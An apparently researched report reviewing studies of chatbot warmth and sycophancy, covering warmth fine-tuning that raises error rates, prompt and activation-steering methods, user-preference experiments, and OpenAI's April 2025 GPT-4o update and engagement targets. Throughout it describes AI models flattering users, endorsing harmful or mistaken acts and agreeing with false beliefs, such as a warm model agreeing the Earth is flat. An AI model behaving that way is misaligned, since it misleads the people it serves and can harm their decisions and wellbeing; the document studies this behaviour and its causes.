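The test was poorly suited to detecting a loss of warmth. Every model was told to "be warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations", which removed much of any difference in their default tone. All three scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for one to stand out. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than the one that replaced GPT-4o for most users. The scoring rewarded emotional attunement and validation but did not measure sycophancy separately, so a flattering answer could have scored well.

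Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent and so produced occasional striking insights, which people remember better than steady competence. But its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's (a standard deviation of 0.73 against 0.63), and they do not list empathy among the measures whose spread differed significantly. The scores of o4-mini varied more than GPT-4o's, yet o4-mini inspired no comparable movement. They attribute this to o4-mini being mainly a tool for developers, but it was also in ChatGPT's menu, so the theory remains a guess.

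There is better evidence that empathy and judgement do not always go together. In a scripted conversation with a lonely retiree who becomes dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score for detecting a crisis fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth turn, while GPT-5-mini's stayed at almost 10. In other research, people rated GPT-4's replies about 31% more empathetic than human-written ones, although the model relied on flattery, emojis and stock reassurance. Users who say that a model understood them may be responding partly to these habits.

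*Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) tried to measure the change in tone directly, but the attempt failed. It gave nine models word-based scores, with GPT-5 getting zero for warmth, and treats this as objective support for users' complaints. But GPT-5's replies in that test averaged 8 in length, against 1,018 for GPT-4o, so the software had almost no text to score. Among the seven models that gave normal replies, GPT-4o ranked only sixth for warmth, behind GPT-3.5, so counting friendly words evidently misses most of what GPT-4o's admirers valued.

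Together, these tests suggest that GPT-5 flattered much less than GPT-4o and was somewhat more formal and worse at simply listening. The drop in flattery is better established, because tests with different methods agree on it. Nobody has measured how much each change contributed to the protest.

### What happened when researchers trained models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the most thorough experiment on whether warmth itself causes errors, published in *Nature* in April as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, asked GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or accuracy, and checked 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: an August 2024 version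 of GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral Small and Alibaba's Qwen. People rated the fine-tuned models' answers as warmer than those of the original models.

The researchers asked each model questions with known answers before and after warmth training, covering general trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades against human ones. On average, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points. A hypothetical model that got 12 of 100 questions wrong before training would get about 19 wrong afterward. The increase was largest on medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on trivia (4.9).

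The researchers also repeated the questions with added sentences in which the user mentioned a feeling, a relationship to the chatbot, or a mistaken belief. In their illustration, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that it is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
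|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| A feeling of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and a feeling | 12.1 |

The researchers' abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. Those figures presumably describe the harder cases. Even the average increase would matter to GPT-4o's most attached users, many of whom confided in it when they were sad.

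Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on knowledge. The warm models' answers were shorter, but length accounted for little of the difference in error rates. In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the original models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If fine-tuning alone had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have made them too.

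Using the system prompt to tell a model to be warm also led to more errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of training. Qwen's accuracy fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. This is relevant to tone settings such as Friendly.

The published version is more cautious than the July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The researchers changed the title to say that warmth training "can" reduce accuracy. The main result barely changed, but they added GPT-4o to the cold control, and the share of comparisons in which cold models were significantly more accurate than warm ones fell from around 90% to 79%.

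A company might be able to make a model warm without making it sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues counted "validating language" as part of warmth, so they trained their models to validate users as well as to be friendly. A company could instead reward a kind tone while penalising undeserved agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every method of adding warmth would have the same effect. They suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but leave open whether that would work.

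### Whether warmth was really the cause

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged that result in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training set from the same public source as a larger set of 15,870 conversations, and made three versions of it, one with warm replies, one with replies in a tone suited to the subject, and one with ChatGPT's original replies. They trained three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on each version.

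The models trained on the original replies also got worse, often by as much as those trained on the warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, Llama's score fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either set of replies. DeepSeek's score on trivia fell from 0.49 to 0.35 with the original replies but only to 0.44 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the decline came from training on chatty, many-turn conversations and then testing on single factual questions.

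Their result conflicts with the cold control, but differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and all of their trained models were small. Ibrahim and colleagues had already noticed that only their smallest model lost general knowledge. Cold rewrites also cut replies down to their content, which may help a model answer factual questions, whereas the original ChatGPT replies keep their padding. The fairest conclusion is that fine-tuning alone can make a small model less accurate, and that warmth probably adds errors in larger ones.

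Shi and colleagues then tried to avoid the trade-off. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples whose subjects matched their tests and varied the tone by subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support, and firm for questions that push a model towards agreeing. For comparison, they made a version with warm replies throughout. The table gives two of their results as percentages. Honesty means that a model under pressure does not contradict what it otherwise states to be true. The other measure is how often a model avoided the sycophantic choice when it had to pick between answers.

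| Model and measure | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen, honesty | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek, honesty | 68 | 55 | 62 |
| Llama, avoided sycophancy | 3.7 | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| Qwen, avoided sycophancy | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek, avoided sycophancy | 4.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Uniform warmth did not make the models more sycophantic by this measure, but there was little room for an increase because they already chose the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time. All three became less honest when they were warm throughout, and they were also less honest than when their tone varied. So the paper's title claims more than its data support. This part of the experiment had no version with original replies, so the researchers can't rule out that fine-tuning itself harmed the models here either.

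Suiting the tone to the subject reduced sycophancy, especially in Llama, which avoided it about one time in ten, up from about one in 27. It also made the models somewhat less warm, since the uniformly warm models nearly always scored highest on six measures of empathy. A small trial of reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy raised empathy but made the model slightly more sycophantic and less honest. Shi and colleagues conclude that a company has to train against false agreement directly, because adjusting tone will not remove it.

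### Separating them by instruction

Instructions are cheaper than retraining. Shi and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini several system prompts. When the prompt asked for warmth everywhere, the model's trivia score fell from 0.73 to 0.62. When it asked for warmth only where the user expressed feelings and for directness on facts, the model got its best trivia score and lost only about one point in mathematics. But on Llama, a prompt for general warmth raised the mathematics score and halved the medical reasoning score, so a company can't assume that an instruction will have the same effect on another model. Both models remained highly sycophantic under every prompt.

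Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had more success with newer models and a better test. In their test, a language model plays a user who talks to a chatbot for five messages, repeating requests and pushing back as a real person might. Another model judges whether the chatbot gave in without good reason, and separately whether it acknowledged what the user had shared. If the woman with the candle shop said how excited she was, a reply that only worked out the rent would fail on acknowledgement, and "go for it" would fail on sycophancy. The judge also checks whether the reply would still address that particular user without its warm words, so stock sympathy doesn't pass.

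Pulipaka and colleagues told eight current models to put accuracy first. This sharply reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made all of them more likely to ignore or misdescribe what the user had said about themselves. The researchers then wrote a prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tried it on four of the models. The pattern is clearest in the results for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

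| Instruction | Conversations failed for sycophancy | Conversations failed for poor acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Firm and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The combined prompt cut sycophancy by about half or more in each of the four models and left at most two failures of acknowledgement in 110 conversations. This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can be both considerately warm and less sycophantic, but it is incomplete. Gemini was still sycophantic in a quarter of the conversations, more than with the blunt instruction. The researchers also tuned the prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, and they warn that it may not work as well elsewhere.

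Their results also help explain the GPT-5 launch. A company that optimises only against sycophancy may produce a model that states the facts but ignores the user, and the sycophancy score will show only an improvement. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5 had this weakness.

### Separating them inside the model

Some researchers look for the traits in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it writes. They usually record the activations for replies that show a behaviour and for replies that don't, then subtract the second average from the first to get a direction. Steering means adding this direction to the activations as the model writes, which makes the behaviour more likely, or subtracting it, which makes the behaviour less likely.

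The experiments in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and flattering the user, and changed each behaviour without disturbing the others. If that holds in commercial models, a company could stop a chatbot from endorsing errors and still let it agree with people who are right. But a model that agrees with fewer false claims may flatter as much as before. The tests with known answers that Ibrahim and colleagues used mostly measure false agreement, so their work gives stronger direct evidence about agreement than about praise, which is what users who complain about "Great start" object to.

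*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguishes giving way out of warmth, agreeing for social reasons and yielding to avoid conflict. The replies look so similar that strong language models have trouble telling them apart, but the activations differ. The ordinary instruction-trained model most resembled the one that yields to avoid conflict. If other chatbots are like it, much of their sycophancy has little to do with friendliness and would remain if they were made colder. Grok 4.6 is a partial example. It was the coldest of the eight models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested with an ordinary prompt, and it still gave way in about a quarter of the sycophancy conversations.

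The two studies show that warmth and flattery have different internal causes in the models tested, so a change in one does not have to change the other. Neither study shows that a company can make a product used by millions of people warmer and less flattering.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible reasons why warmth training brings errors. People who write warmly often avoid contradicting each other, so a model that has learned from their text may connect the two habits. Or the people who rate answers may reward warmth over correctness. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) supports the first explanation. Its comparison of several open models at successive stages of training indicates that sycophancy arises mainly while a model learns from text and from example answers, before any training on people's preferences. If so, a developer would have to change the examples as well as the reward.

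### How an outsider could check a company's claim

OpenAI's claim that its August 2025 update made GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic is plausible on this evidence. The change was small, and an instruction or a little extra training can make a model friendlier without making it much more likely to agree. But sycophancy is also the most likely side effect of added warmth, which is a reason to want proof, and OpenAI gave no figures. The tests it published that autumn compared the 15 August version of GPT-5 with the 3 October version, so they don't show what the August change did.

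OpenAI also had a recent reason to distrust a clean test result. It later admitted that before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, its offline tests had generally looked good and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

An outside check would compare the version from just before a change of tone with the one just after, and would need to do several things that no single study here has done:

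- It would use ChatGPT itself, since Kirgis and colleagues got different results through the API.
- It would run for several turns. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, 94% of the sycophantic failures the judge cited came after the first reply.
- Some users would state a false belief and say that they were sad, the combination of cues that did most to expose the warm models in the *Nature* experiment.
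- People who did not know which version they were reading would score flattery, false agreement and acknowledgement separately.

The test would also have to be large enough to detect a rise in sycophancy if there were one. Suppose that 2% of a model's replies are sycophantic, the rate Surge AI found for GPT-5, and a friendlier tone raises this to 3%. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 3,800 conversations with each version. Surge AI's comparison had 850. Fewer would be needed if the conversations were designed to elicit sycophancy. If the old version was sycophantic in 30% of them and the new one in 45%, the same proportional rise, about 160 with each version would be enough.

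The largest obstacle to such a test is access to both versions of the model. OpenAI changed GPT-5's tone within a day and did not keep the earlier version available in ChatGPT. Researchers could run the test only if OpenAI told them about a change beforehand or let them use both versions for a few weeks afterwards.

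## Whether users prefer flattering answers

People who campaigned for GPT-4o are a poor guide to what other ChatGPT users want, because they cared enough to campaign. Experiments with ordinary adults are a better guide, and in most of them people liked agreeable answers more. But liking an answer can mean several things. Suppose a chatbot encourages a woman to quit her job and open a candle shop. She might rate the answer highly that evening and return the next week with another plan. A year later, after spending her savings on rent, she might wish it had told her to keep her job.

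Researchers have often measured how users rate answers immediately. To study whether users come back, they have mostly asked people what they intend to do. They have hardly measured which answers people endorse on reflection.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published the most detailed study of the question in *Science* in March. They began by testing how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They used three sets of messages:

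- In 3,027 open requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 48% higher.
- In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, the forum had ruled against every poster. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.
- In 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

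One Reddit user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. The Decoder reported that GPT-4o's answer described the user's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

The paper's headline figure is that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, not a ratio, because it matches the average of the three results and nothing can be 49% more than the forum's rate of zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the open requests for advice.

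The rates also count only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. The typical model did one or the other in 885 of its 3,027 answers to open requests, so most of its advice apparently did neither. The answers that did take a side usually supported the user.

### What people rate highly at once

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. They did not know that the forum had ruled against the poster. One of these experiments also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The agreeable version of the chatbot endorsed users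 about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

The table shows how many points the endorsing reply added or removed on seven-point scales.

| What participants rated | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, stated author varied (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
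| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the quarrel | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the flattering reply higher and trusted it more, but it made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

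The preference was consistent but moderate. In the live chat, which comes closest to ordinary use, endorsement raised the stated likelihood of returning by 0.61 points, or 13%, which implies that the critical chatbot scored about 4.7 out of 7. On average, people still leaned towards returning to a chatbot that had told them they were wrong.

Agreement significantly affected how people rated the reply's quality and whether they expected to return, but a warm, human-like tone did not. This casts some doubt on the idea that GPT-4o's admirers missed only its tone, although a single reply about an imaginary quarrel is very different from a year of conversations.

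The experiments also did not include a neutral reply, because Cheng and colleagues found that participants often read neutral replies as mild approval. The results therefore can't distinguish liking flattery from disliking criticism.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar preference in politics. Across three experiments, 3,285 people talked to chatbots that validated or challenged their views on gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. They preferred the validating chatbots and chose to talk to them. The validating chatbots made people's views more extreme and people more certain of them, while the challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. People who talked to the validating chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

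The last of these experiments tested validation and facts separately. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that some chatbots gave participants facts about the topic, while others only agreed or disagreed. Validation made the conversation enjoyable, but a one-sided choice of facts hardened people's views the most. The paper was still a preprint in January 2026 and had not yet been peer reviewed.

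Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues' study lacked. Some of the same researchers had run the warmth-training experiment in *Nature*, but this time they changed only the model's instructions, using a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's view. For the neutral chatbot, the model wrote an answer and then removed any validating language. Both chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so they differed mainly in whether they agreed with the user.

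In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots. The sycophantic one scored about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) higher for emotional support, and higher still for recognising the user's strengths. It scored no better for practical advice. People evidently like validation for its own sake, not only as a relief from criticism, but they don't seem to mistake it for better information.

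All of these are immediate ratings, which participants gave within minutes of reading an answer.

### When users notice the flattery

People can react badly to a chatbot that flatters them too openly. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) asked 224 Americans to discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. The chatbot either shifted to the participant's opinion or kept giving both sides, and it either complimented the participant or stayed neutral in tone. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale.

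| Tone | Agreed with the user | Gave both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants found the chatbot's agreement least authentic when it came with compliments, and those who found the chatbot less authentic trusted it less. In written comments, 26 participants who had talked to the chatbot that complimented and agreed with them were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". If the four groups were about the same size, those 26 were nearly half of that chatbot's users.

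Agreement in a neutral tone had the opposite effect. One participant who got that version noticed that the chatbot agreed with him but attributed this to the quality of his argument: "I think I was making good points". Among people who began with a view for or against self-driving cars, 73% of those who talked to the neutral, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened it, compared with 57% of those who heard both sides in the same tone. The users who seem to have been least suspicious were thus the most likely to keep or strengthen their views.

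The differences in authenticity are small, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81. Compliments also made the chatbot feel more like a person, and people who felt this trusted it more. Sun and Wang's results are better evidence that flattery can backfire than that it usually does.

Flattery also reduces trust when users can see that it has misled them. The 2024 paper *Flattering to Deceive* describes an experiment in which 100 people worked through a task with a chatbot's help. Those whose chatbot agreed with false claims relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards, while trust rose in the comparison group. These participants were dealing with facts, whereas someone who asks whether she was right to quarrel with her sister may never get an answer that she can check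 the chatbot against. This difference probably helps explain why Cheng and colleagues found more trust in the flattering model while this experiment found less.

The best-known case of users rejecting flattery is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Testers had seemed to like it, but users mocked it publicly after its release. One possible reason for the difference is that a tester sees the model praise one idea, which may seem deserved, while people who compare screenshots see it praise everyone's ideas. The mockery doesn't show that most users disliked the update, because people who enjoyed it had less reason to post about it. OpenAI said it watched early usage and feedback over the weekend before withdrawing the update, but it published no figures for either.

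These findings fit the earlier study of five levels of validation, in which answers stopped feeling warmer once validation passed a certain level. They also suggest that complaints are a poor way to detect sycophancy, because users are less likely to object to a calm answer that leaves out opposing facts than to gushing praise, which they can see. Yet Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts did most to change people's views.

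### Whether people come back

Most evidence on whether users come back is about what they intend to do. Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to consult the same source again, and Sun and Wang asked whether they intended to keep using the chatbot. People often don't do what they expect to, so these answers can't be treated as return rates.

Choosing between chatbots is somewhat closer to real behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order, and then pick the one they would most want to keep talking to. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with about 33% expected by chance. The order of the conversations and the topic made no significant difference.

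People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity. So a blunter manner attracts some people when they want an outside opinion, but none of these experiments found a task in which most people chose it.

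Nearly half of the participants still chose a chatbot that didn't flatter them. Surge AI's evaluators were similarly divided between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The public therefore seems to lean towards agreeable chatbots, but opinion is divided.

The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks to see whether the appeal of flattery wears off. They assigned each participant to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it 12 times. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical support could do harm.

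Throughout the three weeks, people found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and understanding, and felt better after talking to it. Their sense that it understood them grew, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among users of the neutral chatbot, a small effect.

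Dropout could have shown whether people wanted to return to a chatbot, but participants were paid for their time and got a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions. About 84% of those with a chatbot completed them all, with no significant difference between the chatbots. This is weak evidence about people who can close the app whenever they like.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, who were free to stop, and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who replied, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots. Some of the 743 who did not reply had probably stopped too, and depending on how many, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 72%. The study did not compare more and less flattering chatbots, so it can't show whether flattery kept anyone using them. It did find that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, through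 less contact with other people, so a high rate of continued use would not show that users were better off.

The missing evidence is a test that gives similar, unpaid users versions of a chatbot that differ mainly in sycophancy, then counts how many still use each version weeks later. Companies can run that test. OpenAI already looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests, but it has not published how sycophancy affects usage.

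### What people endorse on reflection

A user who gives a conversation a thumbs-up when it ends may think differently of it a month later. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closest to comparing these ratings with users' later opinions. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, used software to look for conversations with Claude that might lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Some of these conversations were plainly sycophantic, with Claude confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them. Others were not, such as those in which Claude wrote every message a user sent to a romantic partner.

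Severe cases were rare, with even the most common type appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations the team analysed. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were lower where users voiced regret. Some, including one who wrote "It wasn't me", wished they hadn't sent messages that Claude had drafted.

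This suggests that people can rate an answer highly and later regret what it led them to do. But only some users rate their conversations, and the software made mistakes. The data also include regret only if a user told Claude about it, so people who regretted a conversation and never came back are missing. The sample therefore can't show how many satisfied users later changed their minds.

People's stated wishes before they use a chatbot are another clue to their considered preferences. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal problem and rate how much they would value different kinds of help. People wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths far more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both. In the choice experiment, though, the most popular chatbot was the one that made people feel understood.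 Participants may have discovered a benefit they hadn't expected, or chosen what was pleasant over what they came for.

Flattery may also have downsides that users don't connect to the chatbot. After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. The researchers link the difference to how close the chatbot came to understanding participants as well as the people in their lives did. Few people would notice a change of 0.19 points, and fewer would trace it to a chatbot, so users are unlikely to consider it when deciding whether to keep using one.

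People also can't reject flattery on reflection if they don't recognise it. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest". Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased and the ones that challenged them were highly biased. If users reward chatbots for seeming fair, they will sometimes be rewarding them for taking their side.

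To test directly whether people would still prefer flattery once they understood it, researchers could let them use both kinds of chatbot for a few weeks. They would then reveal how each one had been instructed, show participants what the flattering one had left out of its answers, and ask which they wanted to keep. None of these studies did this. The defenders of GPT-4o had at least heard the criticism that it flattered them, and they still wanted it back. Their preference was considered to some degree, but most of them had probably never compared its answers with franker ones to the same questions.

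## Whether user demand makes models more sycophantic

Most people in the experiments tended to prefer a chatbot that agreed with them, but that preference changes a model only if a company acts on it. A company can train on users' ratings, release whichever version users return to most, or give in to complaints. OpenAI appears to have done all three in 2025. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI published an account of its mistake a week later. The #Keep4o protest began more than three months after that update, so the push towards flattery came from routine feedback rather than a campaign.

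### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately.

Some of the staff who talk to each model before release thought the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this hands-on testing, and the company had no pre-release test that measured it. The A/B test suggested that users liked the new version, so OpenAI released it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

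The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a harsher account, which the New York Times published in November 2025. In that account, the candidate version, which staff called "HH", won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it to improve engagement.

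The two accounts disagree about whether anyone had identified the problem before the release. If the Times is right, OpenAI knowingly accepted some sycophancy in exchange for more use, whereas OpenAI says it missed the problem. In both accounts, user data outweighed staff judgement.

The Times report also offers a rare clue about what unpaid users do, rather than what they tell researchers they would do. They apparently returned more often to HH, a flattering model. But HH may have differed from its rivals in other ways, and The Decoder doesn't report how large the difference in return visits was.

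OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on Monday 28 April. On Tuesday afternoon Altman posted that all free users had it back and that paying users would probably follow later that day, Fortune reported.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but The Decoder reported that it also had problems with sycophancy. OpenAI's later figures support The Decoder. In the company's tests that summer, the latest GPT-4o scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery but left a model that still flattered users a good deal, and in August its admirers campaigned to keep it.

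Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes two staff members who explained the failure differently. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design, blamed a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. Both causes may have contributed, since editing the system prompt did reduce the problem. But OpenAI also had to restore the old model, so training was probably the larger cause.

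### How an extra reward signal can change the winner

Giving more weight to users' approval can make a flattering answer win. In an invented example, two changes that are harmless separately can together have this effect, even if the company leaves its old signals unchanged.

Suppose a model writes two answers to the woman who wants to open a candle shop. A primary signal scores them against the company's standards, including its rule against flattery. A new signal scores each by how likely she is to give it a thumbs-up.

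| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs-up signal |
|---|---|---|
| Frank: "The rent is more than you'd make" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Flattering: "Go for it!" | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The total reward is:

reward = primary signal + w × thumbs-up signal

Here w is the weight on the new thumbs-up signal. The frank answer scores 0.20 higher on the primary signal and 0.40 lower on thumbs-up, so it still has the higher total score at any w below 0.5.

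If the company also improves the model's memory, the flattering answer can mention the candles she made for her sister's wedding, and its thumbs-up score rises from 0.90 to 1.00. The table shows the total rewards with w at 0.45.

| What the company changed | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.800 | 0.600 | Frank |
| Memory only | 0.800 | 0.600 | Frank |
| Thumbs-up signal only | 1.025 | 1.005 | Frank |
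| Both | 1.025 | 1.050 | Flattering |

An engineer who tested each change alone would have approved both. Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment of the April update was that changes that had looked good separately may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. The company said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. In the example, the flattering answer ends up only slightly ahead, but training repeats such comparisons over a great many answers and makes the winning kind more likely each time.

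A company can also use a reward signal to reduce sycophancy, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 against a sycophancy score. If the flattering answer scored 0.5 for sycophancy and the frank one zero, a penalty with a weight of only 0.1 would cut the flattering answer's total to 1.000, and the frank answer would again have the higher total. The penalty works only on flattery that the scoring system recognises.

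Dropping users' ratings altogether would discard useful information, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead.

According to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a 2023 Anthropic study found that assistants trained on human feedback gave biased feedback, copied users' mistakes and adapted their answers to users' beliefs. Some later work traces most sycophancy to earlier stages of training, so ratings may mainly strengthen a tendency the model already has. OpenAI likewise thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift in April, and did not treat it as the only cause.

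### Other ways users influence a model

Training is only one of the points at which users' preferences affect what ChatGPT does.

| Where preferences enter | What OpenAI uses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | The April 2025 update |
| Choosing a version to release | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage in A/B tests | The version called HH |
| Choosing a model for each message | How often users switch models and which answers they prefer | GPT-5's router |
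| Decisions about the default tone | Complaints and protests | The friendlier GPT-5 of 15 August 2025 |

A company could remove ratings from training and still end up with a flattering model. If it built several candidates with slightly different manners for each update and always released the one that brought users back most often, it would tend to choose the more agreeable ones. GPT-4o had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by May 2025.

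Protest plays a part only at the last of these points, where staff read the complaints and decide what to do. The other three use the behaviour of people who may never have thought about a chatbot's personality. A company may take a thumbs-up on a kind answer as evidence of how the next version should treat a person in trouble, even though the user didn't mean it that way.

### Usage targets and the "code red"

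According to The Decoder's summary of the Times report, daily and weekly return rates became the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In October 2025 he declared a "Code Orange" because of what he called the greatest competitive pressure OpenAI had ever faced. Users were not connecting emotionally with GPT-5, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

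OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November and presented it as warmer by default. The timing suggests that the usage target influenced the tone, but OpenAI had already begun making GPT-5 warmer in August, after the first complaints. A faster or more accurate chatbot could also have brought people back.

Return rates are a risky target mainly because the company sees the benefits of flattery much sooner than the harm. Its usage data shows when a satisfied user comes back the next day, but doesn't connect the chatbot to losses that follow a year later.

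Altman raised the alarm again at the start of December, after Google released its Gemini 3 model. AP, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that he told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, and to delay other products. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes this "code red" as an eight-week effort to hold off Google.

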